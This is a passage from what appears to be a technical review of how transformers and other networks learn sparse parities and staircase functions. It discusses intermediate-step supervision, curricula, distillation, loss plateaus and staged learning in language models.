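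*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2-style transformers with and without running products as intermediate steps. The models had one to four layers and one to four heads, and the experiments counted the fresh examples each model needed before it got every validation example right. At $d = 30$, this count grew exponentially as $k$ went from 1 to 4 without the intermediate steps, and was much lower with them.

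At $d = 100$, a model with one layer and one head did not learn parities of four or more bits within ten million examples. The failure at four bits is not surprising, since the conjecture gives a million training steps before any constant factor. With the intermediate steps, the model learned parities of 20 to 100 bits, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of bits, $k$. The leap alone doesn't predict this growth, because all the intermediate steps train on the same examples, but the growth is far slower than that of $d^{k-1}$.

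One of their comparisons also shows that the answers alone contain enough information to learn the parity, and that intermediate steps make this information easier for gradient descent to use. For a six-bit parity at $d = 20$, nearly all the direct models eventually learned the parity from the answers alone when trained on 10,000 examples for up to 1,000 passes. With the intermediate steps, five passes were enough.

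A four-layer model also learned this parity without intermediate steps from 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million, much like the transformers in *Sometimes less is more*.

### What the guarantees assume

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that one gradient step can be enough to learn a parity of any size. The proof assumes that the number of hidden bits, $k$, is a power of two, and arranges these bits in a binary tree. For eight bits, the model first writes the products of four pairs, then multiplies those products in pairs to get two more, and finally multiplies those two to get the answer. In general, the model writes $k-1$ tokens in $\log_2 k$ levels.

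The transformer has one layer and one head, and its attention depends only on position. To compute a token, the head should give half its weight to each of the two tokens below that token in the tree. Their average is ±1 if they agree and 0 if they differ. The feed-forward layer is a fixed function that turns ±1 into +1 and 0 into −1, so its output is the product of the two tokens. Because this layer is fixed, training only has to learn which positions to attend to.

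The gradient finds the correct pair of earlier tokens by multiplying each pair by the label and summing over the $N$ examples. For the correct pair, the product is +1 in every example, so the sum is $N$. For any other pair, the product is ±1 at random, so the sum is only about $\sqrt N$ in size. The push towards the correct positions is of order $1/d^2$, as in Han and Ghoshdastidar's proof for two bits. With teacher forcing, every token in the tree gets such a push at the same time. The theorem therefore requires slightly more than $d^2$ examples, whatever the value of $k$. It also requires a step size slightly larger than $d^2$.

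They compare this result with a lower bound for training without intermediate labels, where $k$ is proportional to $d$. The comparison is limited because the bound lets an adversary choose the gradient errors and is weak unless $N$, the number of examples, is very large. With $N$ at least $d^{11+\epsilon}$ and the same tolerance for gradient errors, the bound shows that training needs more than about $d^{\epsilon/4}$ steps. Ruling out even $d$ steps therefore takes $\epsilon = 4$, or $d^{15}$ examples. With exponentially many examples, the bound rules out any polynomial number of steps.

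Oddly, the proven difficulty increases with the amount of data. Accidental correlations in a small dataset keep the parities from being perfectly orthogonal, which weakens the proof.

The lower bound by Wen and colleagues concerns memory instead of gradient errors. If a model has less than about $dk$ bits of memory and goes through its data only a constant number of times, it needs a number of examples exponential in $k$, because it can't store enough about past examples to work out the hidden positions. This bound applies to ordinary mini-batch SGD, without an adversary. However, at $d = 30$ and $k = 4$ the limit is around 120 bits, and any GPT-2-style model has far more memory than that, so the theorem doesn't explain the failures in their own experiments.

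The positive theorem shows that a simplified one-layer transformer learns the running products from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, in a constant number of SGD steps. The proof follows the sorting argument. Once the model takes the current token into account, the next one correlates with exactly one input bit, and the attention settles on that bit. The theorem uses finite samples instead of exact averages, but the result holds only for a special starting point with uniform attention and fixed embeddings, and only when $k$ lies between $d/\log^5(d/\delta)$ and $d/\log^4(d/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. With natural logarithms, this range contains no whole number until $d$ is in the thousands.

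Intermediate labels can help even when the leap is 1. According to *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that a single softmax attention head cannot learn sparse AND or OR, which both have leap 1, without extra supervision, but can with teacher forcing. The failure probably reflects the limits of such a small model, since Altabaa and colleagues' four-layer transformers learned both functions directly. So a benefit from intermediate steps isn't by itself evidence of a large leap.

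### Keeping the step labels the same

A more informative comparison keeps the labels for the intermediate steps and changes only the earlier tokens that the model sees. Kim and Suzuki ran one with $d = 64$, $k = 32$ and 100,000 examples. They trained four versions of their one-layer transformer for 350 passes over the data:

- With only the final answer as a label, the model stayed at chance. More layers did not help.
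- With labels for every step but no teacher forcing, the model learned some of the steps. However, its final answers never improved on chance, and training eventually became unstable.
- With the same labels and teacher forcing, the model learned the parity.
- With the same labels and no teacher forcing, but with a filter that blocks unreliable steps, it also learned the parity, one level of the tree at a time.

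The second and third versions had identical labels, so the number of labels can't explain the difference. In the second version, the model had to build each step on its own earlier tokens. Until those were correct, it had no easier way to compute a token high in the tree than as a parity of many input bits.

The filter in the fourth version can easily detect untrained steps because a head with nearly uniform attention produces an average close to 0, which the feed-forward layer turns into −1 for almost every input. The filter runs the model on extra unlabelled random strings and sets later steps to zero until the previous level gives varied outputs. Kim and Suzuki prove that training succeeds in $\log_2 k$ updates with this filter if the weights are rounded to whole numbers after each update. Their experiment left out the rounding.

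*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* extends the comparison to reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own steps and training makes rewarded ones more likely. The order in which the model learns the steps turns out to depend on how each step is judged:

| Training method | Earlier steps the model sees | Correct value for a step | Learning order |
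|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with teacher forcing | The correct ones | Computed from the input | All steps together |
| Supervised, without teacher forcing | Its own | Computed from the input | One level after another |
| Reinforcement, reward for each step | Its own | Follows from its own previous step | All steps together |
| Reinforcement, reward for each step | Its own | Computed from the input | Can be one level after another |
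| Reinforcement, reward for the final answer | Its own | Only the final answer counts | Almost no signal for parities |

Suppose that $z_1z_2 = +1$ but the model has written −1 for it, and that $z_3 = +1$. The first rule computes the next product from the input, which gives +1, while the second computes it from what the model wrote, which gives −1. Under the second rule, the correct value is always a product of two visible tokens, even after a mistake, so every step is a two-bit problem from the beginning. Under the first rule, the value is a three-bit parity of the input until the model gets $z_1z_2$ right. The leap account therefore predicts the learning orders in the table.

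The proofs cover parity, AND and OR on a one-layer transformer. They assume exact averages over the data and a training rule that updates each weight by the sign of its gradient. Attention at each level of the tree can reach only the level below, which the paper treats as a stand-in for pretraining. In a small experiment with $d = 20$, $k = 16$ and 50,000 examples, the signs of the gradients matched the predictions. With a reward for each step, the first gradient favoured the right positions at all four levels. In supervised training without teacher forcing, the first gradient was non-zero only for the first level, the second gradient only for the second level, and so on.

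This theorem holds without a filter, although the unfiltered version of Kim and Suzuki's model failed. One likely reason for the difference is the restricted attention. Another is that the theorem's model turns each token it generates into exactly +1 or −1. Kim and Suzuki's model passes fractional values from one step to the next, so small errors can build up.

For a reward based only on the final answer, the paper bounds how much the gradient can vary across possible targets by a constant divided by the number of targets. When all $2^d$ parities are candidates, the gradient contains almost no information about which one is correct. With four hidden bits among 100, there are 3.9 million possible targets, the same number as in the direct search, so writing out steps has no obvious advantage if nobody checks them. The paper concludes that comparisons between supervised and reinforcement learning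 should account for how each method judges the intermediate steps. Otherwise, a difference in feedback could be mistaken for a difference between the training methods.

### Easier examples of a harder task

Easier training examples can provide a staircase even if each example has only one label. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that is a chain of lookups. Suppose a prompt includes the facts that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, a model also needs the fact that quarterbacks play football, which is not in the prompt.

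In the formal version there are $n$ objects, and $k$ is the number of stages instead of the number of hidden bits. The input contains $k$ permutations $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$ of the objects and a starting object $x$. The target alternates them with $k$ hidden permutations $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, which never change:

$$f(\sigma, x) = \sigma_k(\pi_k(\cdots\sigma_2(\pi_2(\sigma_1(\pi_1(x))))\cdots)).$$

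About $kn\log n$ examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations. But a statistical query learner that sees only full $k$-stage examples needs either at least $n^{ck}$ queries or a tolerance as small as $n^{-ck}$, for some constant $c > 0$. The proof uses a large family of targets that agree with one another hardly more often than chance, so each query rules out only a few of them, as with parities. Because the tolerance corresponds to sampling error, either the running time or the number of examples must grow exponentially with $k$.

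The difficulty goes away if the training data also include shorter chains. A transformer with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers trains on chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $k$ stages, which may start at any stage. The first layer learns the hidden permutations. Each later layer joins two chains from the layer below into one of twice the length. Wang and colleagues prove that this curriculum works with about $k^4n^6$ examples for each chain length, up to logarithmic factors. That number is polynomial in $k$ and $n$, but it is about a billion for $k = 16$ and $n = 5$.

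Training on a mix of all chain lengths from the start also provably works. A layer gets almost no gradient while the layer below it still has uniform attention, because the averages it receives carry no useful signal. The layers therefore learn one after another, from short chains to long ones, even though the training data isn't presented in that order.

The proofs use a transformer that has no feed-forward layers and starts with embeddings and some weights that already fit the solution. A standard transformer trained with Adam showed the same contrast. It failed to learn chains of four stages from four-stage examples alone, but learned them from a mixture of 100,000 examples with one, two or four stages.

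Wang and colleagues compare their curriculum to a staircase, but its short chains also give direct information about the hidden permutations. In a one-stage example, the answer is $\sigma_1(\pi_1(x))$. Since $\sigma_1$ is part of the input, inverting it gives $\pi_1(x)$, which is one entry of a hidden permutation. The mixture doesn't need more labels than the four-stage data, but some of its labels are much easier to use. Short chains with *different* hidden permutations would be a suitable control. If they helped as much, the benefit would have to come from general practice at lookups.

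Abbe and colleagues found a similar effect on the cycle task. Their smallest transformer had previously failed on $\ell = 7$, but when they trained it on an equal mix of sizes 2 to 7, it began to do better than chance on that size within the first 30,000 steps. Only a sixth of the examples were of size 7. The model learned the sizes in order. They also tried introducing each new size only when the model had reached 95% accuracy on the current data. When the earlier sizes stayed in the data, accuracy on the largest size started to rise later than with the mixture but reached 80% slightly sooner. Dropping the earlier sizes made training faster still, but the model forgot them. All these methods were much slower than the scratchpad.

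### Biased inputs first, uniform inputs later

Some inputs make a parity's hidden bits easier to find, although the parity itself has no shorter version with the same hidden bits and labels. Abbe and colleagues point to earlier results, including Cornacchia and Mossel's *A mathematical model for curriculum learning* (2023), in which parities were easier to learn from biased bits than from uniform ones.

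A strong bias in the input bits makes it much easier to detect which bits are in the parity. With ten hidden bits and a mean of $\mu = 0.9$, so that 95% of the bits are +1, the parity has a covariance of about 0.07 with each of its own bits. It takes roughly 200 examples to detect this covariance, compared with nearly half a million at a mean of 0.5.

Training only on such inputs may not teach the parity. In about 99% of them, at most two of the ten hidden bits are −1, and a polynomial of degree 2 agrees with the parity on all of those. Because transformers have a minimum-degree bias, the model could easily learn something close to that polynomial and then fail on uniform inputs. A second phase of training on uniform inputs would correct this. According to the leap account, this phase should be short, because the model would already have large weights on the right bits.

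This two-phase curriculum would separate the effect of smaller leaps from the effect of extra information better than a scratchpad does, because every example has just one label. In the biased phase, each label carries slightly less information, about 0.91 bits instead of 1, because the label is +1 in two thirds of the examples.

The experiment would also help distinguish leap from degree. The second phase uses the full ten-bit parity on uniform inputs, so a method with fixed features would still need on the order of $d^{10}$ examples, whatever it had learned earlier. If a transformer learned quickly in that phase, it would have to be because it had already found the bits.

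### Learning from a half-trained teacher

In distillation, one network, the student, trains on the predictions of another, the teacher. For a sparse parity, a perfect teacher only reproduces the original labels, so the student faces the same search as it would without a teacher. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) shows that a teacher that hasn't finished training can be more useful. The student first learns from a checkpoint, a copy of the teacher saved partway through training, and then switches to the final version.

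The paper proves that after the first phase of training, the teacher's predictions have a correlation of at least order $1/k$ with each hidden bit, and smaller correlations with the irrelevant bits. Presumably the teacher already has larger weights on the hidden bits but hasn't yet combined them into a parity, so each bit still affects the output separately. For $k = 6$, the student needs a few dozen examples to detect a correlation of about 1/6, up to constants and logarithms. It can then find the hidden bits one at a time, as if the target had leap 1. Wang and colleagues cite this as a result about shallow networks, so the proof doesn't directly cover transformers.

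Comparing the two checkpoints nearly holds the available information fixed, because both come from the same teacher and the final checkpoint's predictions are already enough to identify the hidden bits. A student trained on those predictions is still subject to the original lower bound on the number of examples, while a student trained on the earlier checkpoint's predictions can avoid it. This is because only the earlier checkpoint's predictions contain the low-degree terms in a form that the student's gradient can detect. The student needs less training time, but the teacher must first train long enough to find the hidden bits.

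## What happens inside a transformer during a plateau

A half-trained teacher can help a student because its predictions correlate with the hidden bits before it has learned the parity. So a network can change in useful ways while its loss stays flat. Work on fully connected networks has produced two accounts of this change, and both describe the same process. In transformers, most of the evidence comes from tasks other than sparse parity, and the length of a plateau often depends on quantities that the leap does not include.

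### Two accounts of a flat loss

In the saddle-to-saddle account, training spends most of its time near saddles, where the gradient is almost zero. The network stays near one saddle until a few weights grow large enough for it to leave. The loss then drops quickly, and the network settles near another saddle. In the leap theory, how long it stays at each saddle depends on how many new bits the next term contains. During a plateau, the gradient should be very small, the loss should equal that of the best partial solution, and the weights should change in only a few directions. Smaller starting weights should make the plateau longer.

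In Barak and colleagues' hidden-progress account, the gradient is not quite zero during the plateau. Averaged over all inputs, it is slightly larger on the relevant bits, and SGD adds up this difference over many steps. The weights on those bits should therefore grow steadily while the loss is flat, and the starting weights should largely determine when training succeeds.

### The Fourier gap

A small case shows where the difference in the gradient comes from. Take five input bits, the target $x_1x_2$, and a single neuron that outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and the loss is $-y$ times the output. Gradient descent then pushes the weight on $x_i$ by an amount proportional to

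$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,h(x)\,\big],$$

where $h(x)$ is 1 if at least three of the five bits are +1, and 0 otherwise.

For the relevant bit $x_1$, the product $y\,x_1$ is $x_2$. The neuron is active on 16 of the 32 possible inputs, and $x_2$ is +1 on 11 of those and −1 on 5, so the push is $(11-5)/32 = 3/16$. For the irrelevant bit $x_3$, the product is $x_1x_2x_3$, which is +1 on 7 of the active inputs and −1 on 9, so the push is −1/16. The first gradient therefore raises the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ and slightly lowers the other three, which is enough to identify the two hidden bits even though this neuron could never compute the parity.

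Both pushes are Fourier coefficients of $h$. The coefficient for a relevant bit is the one on the support with that bit removed, and the coefficient for an irrelevant bit is the one on the support with that bit added. Barak and colleagues say that $h$ has a Fourier gap of $\gamma$ if every relevant bit's coefficient is larger in absolute value than every irrelevant bit's coefficient by at least $\gamma$. In the example the gap is 3/16 − 1/16 = 1/8.

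For $d$ bits and a neuron with equal weights, the gap is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, so the number of examples needed is of order $d^{k-1}$, the same as the leap conjecture's estimate for a parity. This requires $k$ to be even. If $k$ is odd and at least 3, symmetry makes both coefficients zero, and the neuron can't detect anything without a bias term (a constant added to its input).

Barak and colleagues use the gap to give a full proof of learning for networks with one hidden layer, but only for even $k$, a special initialization with weights of ±1, and batches of order $d^k$ examples. No such proof exists for ordinary random initialization because little is known about how small the relevant coefficients can be. Exact calculations at $d = 15$ suggest that random weights often give a gap about as large as equal weights do. In a neuron with a sine activation, the gap also grew during training,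 which the theory does not explain.

### Progress that the loss does not show

Several results count against the rival explanation that SGD searches at random until it finds the right support. None of a million runs succeeded early, and very wide networks learned no faster. Barak and colleagues also repeated training from the same initial weights with different random examples. The loss curves and finishing times stayed similar, whereas changing the initial weights changed them a great deal. A random search would depend heavily on which examples were drawn, so runs from the same initial weights should have finished at very different times.

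To follow the progress directly, they tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. Steady drift adds up faster than random movement, so the relevant weights should eventually account for the largest change. This measure rose throughout the plateau, clearly faster than in training on random labels. The loss began to fall only once the relevant weights had outgrown all the irrelevant ones.

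Barak and colleagues made these measurements on the sine-wave neuron and a small fully connected network, but not on their transformer. The Fourier gap is therefore a plausible explanation of how the transformer learned, though they did not observe it there.

### How the accounts fit together

Barak and colleagues also analyse a network simple enough to solve exactly. They divide the input into $k$ equal blocks, each containing one hidden bit, and the network multiplies together $k$ weighted sums, one per block. With the same loss as before, the average gradient is zero on every irrelevant weight. If the relevant weights all start at the same value, they stay equal to one another, and their common value $v$ obeys

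$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^{\,k-1}.$$

Both accounts follow from this equation. The right-hand side is zero at the saddle $v = 0$, so training moves slowly near it. But $v$ never stops growing, and that growth is the hidden progress.

For $d = 100$, $k = 4$ and all weights starting at 1, the equation has an exact solution, which reaches infinity after a finite time. Over the first 75% of that time, each relevant weight doubles, but accuracy stays at 50.03% because the 24 irrelevant weights in each block together still outweigh the relevant one. Accuracy is still only about 52% after 93% of the time, and it exceeds 99% only in about the last 0.5% of the time.

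The length of the plateau depends on the starting weights as well as on $k$. If $v$ starts at $v_0$ and $k$ is at least 3, the total time is $v_0^{-(k-2)}/(k-2)$, so halving the starting weights makes a four-bit parity take four times as long. If $k = 2$, growth is exponential, and the time increases only with the logarithm of $1/v_0$. The leap theory's power of $d$ comes from assuming starting weights of about $1/\sqrt d$ in this calculation. A plateau that lengthens when the starting weights shrink is therefore not evidence against the leap theory, but comparisons across values of $d$ must use the same rule for setting those weights.

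### Gradual rank increase

In a transformer, the attention scores depend on the product of two trained matrices, the query and key matrices. The product of the value and output matrices determines what an attention head passes on. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) proves that such products can lead to saddle-to-saddle training.

They assume that these matrices are diagonal, so that each entry of a product is simply $uv$, for two trained numbers $u$ and $v$. Let $g$ be the strength with which the loss pushes the product upwards. Then

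$$\frac{du}{dt} = v\,g, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u\,g,$$

so the sum $u + v$ grows at a rate of $g$ times itself. If the numbers start at a tiny size $\alpha$, the sum is about $\alpha e^{gt}$, and it reaches order 1 after a time of about

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{g}.$$

The entry with the largest $g$ reaches a significant size first, while the others are still negligible. The loss drops, the pushes on the entries change, and another entry starts to outgrow the rest. At each stage, at most one product in one head increases in rank (the number of independent directions a matrix acts on), and only by one.

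Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the wait, so the initial scale matters less here than for a four-bit parity. If the leap affects the wait, it must do so through $g$. When $g$ is zero for every entry, the theorem's formula makes the wait infinite, much as a network stays stuck on a target with a leap above 1 under the merged-staircase theorem. But Boix-Adserà and colleagues do not calculate $g$ for parities or staircases, and remark only that their results are reminiscent of the earlier finding that rank grows in a sequence set by the leap.

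The proof covers training of the attention weights alone, in infinitely small steps and with smooth activations. It does not apply to some common losses that keep pushing the weights towards infinity, although regularisation might fix this.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues then dropped most of these conditions. They trained image transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained every layer with Adam and cross-entropy, using full matrices. Because ordinary starting weights already have high rank, they measured the difference between the current and initial products. They used a smooth version of rank, which divides the sum of a matrix's squared singular values by the largest of them.

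This stable rank increased gradually during training and stayed low compared with that of the initial weights. The pattern was clearer at smaller initial scales but also appeared at the default one. The experiments therefore agree with the theorem on the direction of change. They are weaker evidence for separate stages, since rank can increase gradually without the loss pausing at each step. Also, none of these tasks has a known leap.

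### Attention as the bottleneck

On tasks with visible plateaus, attention is often the part that is slow to learn. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) mainly studied a transformer with one layer and one head, which used attention without the softmax and was trained on fresh examples. The model read 16 numbers between 1 and 16, and had to copy the first number and then output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17.

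During the plateau, the model already copied the first number correctly but failed on the sums. Its outputs were also repetitive, and within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its output tokens were identical to the next one. The internal vectors at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means identical directions.

Attention improved more steadily than the loss. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention, in absolute value, that fell on the positions needed for each output. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and much of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely fell. This is hidden progress, although the task is not a parity.

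They also intervened on attention during training. When they multiplied attention to the right positions by 10 from the start, the model learned sooner and its internal vectors became less alike. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau longer. They also gave a new model the trained embeddings and attention weights, kept these fixed, and trained the rest, and the plateau largely disappeared. Supplying a trained feed-forward layer instead left a substantial plateau. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the correlation over time, because they show that strengthening or weakening attention to the right positions changes the length of the plateau.

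The order of learning fits the leap theory. Copying requires one number, while each sum requires two, and knowing only one of them rules out just one of the 17 possible answers. But the order would be the same if the model learned simpler terms first. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow on such tasks and how its speed relates to the tasks' complexity.

A plateau may occur partly because attention cannot start learning until the output layer has. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) studies a transformer that must detect whether a string of any length contains a particular unknown symbol. The transformer has one attention head, which computes a weighted average of the symbols, and a linear output layer. If the output layer gives every symbol the same weight, moving attention from one symbol to another cannot change the output, so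 the gradient on attention is zero.

If attention starts out uniform, one gradient step on attention followed by full training of the output layer provably leaves a fixed amount of error for at least one choice of symbol. Training succeeds with one step on the output layer, then one on attention, then full training of the output layer. With $q$ symbols in the alphabet, about $q\log q$ examples are enough. When both layers were trained together, the output weights also separated the right symbol from the others before attention did.

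The earlier proof for two-bit parities did not need this preliminary step because the model's output was a fixed product of its two heads. A trainable output layer may therefore add a delay that the leap does not predict. Attention lags even when the model only has to recognise one symbol, which is an easy search because the symbol's presence correlates with the label. The later layers may have to change before attention does, but if they change quickly, training them in advance shortens the plateau only slightly. This is consistent with the finding that a trained feed-forward layer saves little time.

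### Stages without a large leap

Several recent studies find a series of plateaus on tasks where each piece can be detected by itself. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) generated sequences in which each token depends on the previous 12. The 12 positions form three groups of four. Each group adds its own contribution to the scores for the next token, and the three contributions differ in strength.

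A transformer with three heads learned the groups from strongest to weakest. After 60 steps, all three heads attended mainly to the strongest group. By step 300 one head had moved to the next group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. To check what the model had learned at each stage, Yüksel and colleagues trained other transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions came close to those of each restricted model in turn.

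When they made the groups equally strong, the model learned in two stages instead of three. It learned one group first, apparently by chance, and then the other two together. In the simplified version that they analyse mathematically, the target is a sum of separate contributions from single positions. The natural equivalent of the leap is therefore 1 throughout, and the size of the coefficients determines the order of learning.

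Smaller initial attention weights also slowed learning. When the weights started at exactly zero, the model learned only one pattern, because all the heads were identical and nothing made them diverge. The same kind of symmetry produces the exceptional leap-1 functions that fully connected networks cannot learn. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a related effect in models that learn from examples in their input, where an important product of several trained matrices grows faster if the attention weights start larger.

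*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that even a task where each token depends only on the one before it can produce a repeating cycle of stages. In the paper's data, the next token repeats the current one with probability $\lambda$ and is otherwise drawn at random from a distribution in which one token is much more common than the rest. All the weights in the one-layer transformer start at a tiny size $\varepsilon$.

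At first the attention weights hardly move, because their gradient vanishes when all the weights are near zero. The embeddings and output layer learn how common each token is, which takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ time. The model is then near another saddle, where only the attention weights can grow. They grow exponentially at a rate proportional to $\lambda$, and attention concentrates on the most common token. As the embeddings adapt, this focus weakens. Training slows again until small differences among the rare tokens give the weights a new direction in which to grow. Chen and colleagues saw the same focus and dilution in models trained on WikiText and TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. The length of each plateau depends on the starting weights and the token statistics, although no step requires the model to find several tokens at once.

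Plateaus can also come from a sequence of sub-skills. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, trained a four-layer transformer on a puzzle in which potions turn one stone into another. Each round has eight stones arranged like the corners of a cube, and the model must infer the effect of a potion that its examples leave out. They wrote its accuracy as a product of three probabilities:

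- that the answer is one of the eight stones in this round, out of 108 possible stones;
- given this, that it is in the correct half of the cube;
- given the correct half, that it is exactly the right stone.

The model learned which eight stones to choose from within about 100 passes over the data. By about pass 240, it could pick the right stone within the correct half, but it was still guessing between the halves. It did not reliably choose the correct half until around pass 320. Saha and colleagues attribute this odd order to a shortcut. Each stone's reward value helps to identify its neighbours, and two of the three neighbours lie in the wrong half.

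Adding steps to the puzzle did not delay learning when the examples showed single potions and the question combined two to five of them. When the examples instead showed sequences of potions and the question was about a single one, longer sequences delayed the later stages of learning. The number of tokens that determine an answer therefore doesn't predict the delay by itself. The delay also depends on whether the data include the individual steps. This resembles the benefit of a scratchpad, but nobody has defined a leap for this task.

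These studies do not refute the leap theory, because they do not measure how the length of the plateau grows with $d$. To separate the causes, an experimenter would have to fix the rule for setting the initial scale, the coefficients and the output layer, and vary only the number of irrelevant bits.

### Inside a network learning a sparse parity

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) looks inside networks, including transformers, trained on a sparse parity. The target is the parity of three bits among 40, one of several tasks in the paper on which networks show grokking. The training set was fixed, so the plateau is in test accuracy and begins after the network has fitted its training data.

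The analysis divides each network into an encoder, which turns the input into a final vector, and a readout, the last linear layer. At each checkpoint, it fits a new linear readout, called a probe, to the encoder's vectors. If the probe does better on test inputs than the network's own readout, the encoder contains information that the network is not yet using. On a parity, the probe can do better than chance only if the encoder has begun to combine the right bits.

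They also project the vectors at random onto fewer dimensions and measure how well inputs with different labels stay separated. The fewer dimensions needed to keep them separated, the more robust the representation.

Across the tasks studied, the representation improved gradually before test accuracy rose. The readout adapted faster and favoured the training data, which hid the improvement from test accuracy. This contradicts a popular explanation of grokking, in which a network's features stay essentially fixed at first and change only later.

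The result supports the idea of hidden progress and extends it to repeated data. It does not test the Fourier gap, because the measures apply to any labelled task and do not track the weights or attention on individual bits. The mechanism also differs from that of a plateau on fresh data, where a network cannot memorise a training set, so a readout biased towards that set cannot hide its progress. With repeated data, the length of the delay may reflect the competition between memorising and learning the rule as well as the time needed to find the bits.

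### Models trained on text

Some signs of an early plateau also appear in large language models. Gopalani and Hu had early checkpoints of Pythia, a family of models released for research on training, generate eight tokens for each of 100 science questions. In models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between internal vectors rose from 0.4–0.65 at the start to above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many outputs repeated a single token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, another openly released model, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These signs match those in the small transformers, but Gopalani and Hu did not intervene on attention in the language models, so slow attention may not be the cause.

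Over longer stretches of training, language models shift from using short contexts to using longer ones. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the predictions of more than 1,400 checkpoints with n-gram statistics, which predict a word from the $n-1$ words before it. The models' predictions first came closest to word frequencies, then to two-word statistics, and so on up to five words. As the match with longer contexts improved, the match with shorter ones declined.

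The same sequence appeared in Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that do not use standard attention. From step 80 on, the predictions of matched models with different architectures had a correlation of at least 0.93. The order therefore seems to come mostly from the text and the training task, and an explanation based only on attention would be too narrow.

N-grams consist of neighbouring words, but a prediction may depend on a combination of words that are far apart. To study these interactions, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made artificial copies of WikiText-103 that preserve only interactions among at most a chosen number of tokens. They generated each copy from a transformer whose attention depends only on position and whose activation function squares its input. With $n$ layers, this model can represent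 interactions among at most $2^{n-1}+1$ tokens, which is two for one layer, three for two layers and five for three.

Rende and colleagues then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in the real text, and tested it on the copies. For about 20 passes over the data, its loss was similar on all of them. After about 60 passes, it had stopped improving on the copies with only low-order interactions but kept improving on those with higher-order interactions. They also extended the analysis to TinyStories and to models that predict the next token.

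Their most staircase-like result comes from training the special three-layer model on artificial sequences of 20 tokens that interact in groups of four. The loss plateaued at the lowest value possible with pairwise interactions, then at the lowest possible with three-way interactions, and then fell to its final level. The model was learning interactions of increasing order, and the plateaus were near saddles. The weights in the last layer changed first, then those in the middle layer, then those in the first. Their equations for a two-layer version show why the layers changed in this order. If all the weights start at zero, the last layer has a gradient but the first does not, because the signal to the first layer has to pass through the last.

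N-gram models do resemble a staircase, since each longer context adds one word to the previous one, as each term of a staircase adds one bit. But learning by degree would give the same order, as it would for a plain staircase. The rarity of longer sequences would also produce this order. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a million two-word sequences and a billion three-word ones, so even a program that just counted sequences would need more text to learn the longer ones.

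The terms are also hard to isolate. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) separates the logarithm of a two-word probability into two parts:

$$\log p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \log p(x_t) + \mathrm{PMI}(x_t;\,x_{t-1}).$$

The last term, pointwise mutual information, is what the previous word adds to word frequency. A model can therefore match two-word probabilities fairly well using word frequency alone. The terms of a staircase on uniform bits are orthogonal, so an experimenter can measure each one without this overlap.

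The spacing of saved checkpoints limits what a study can detect. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies the order in which skills emerge in nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 checkpoints from each. These are tens of billions of tokens apart, so a plateau that begins and ends between two of them would not show up in the data.

A test of the leap would have to remove the lower-order interactions and keep the highest-order one, which could be possible with artificial sequences like those of Rende and colleagues. One data set would contain a four-token interaction together with related two- and three-token interactions. Another would contain the same four-token interaction, but the tokens within every pair and triple would be statistically independent. If the leap governs learning, a transformer should take much longer to learn the four-token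 interaction in the second data set, and the difference should grow as irrelevant tokens are added.
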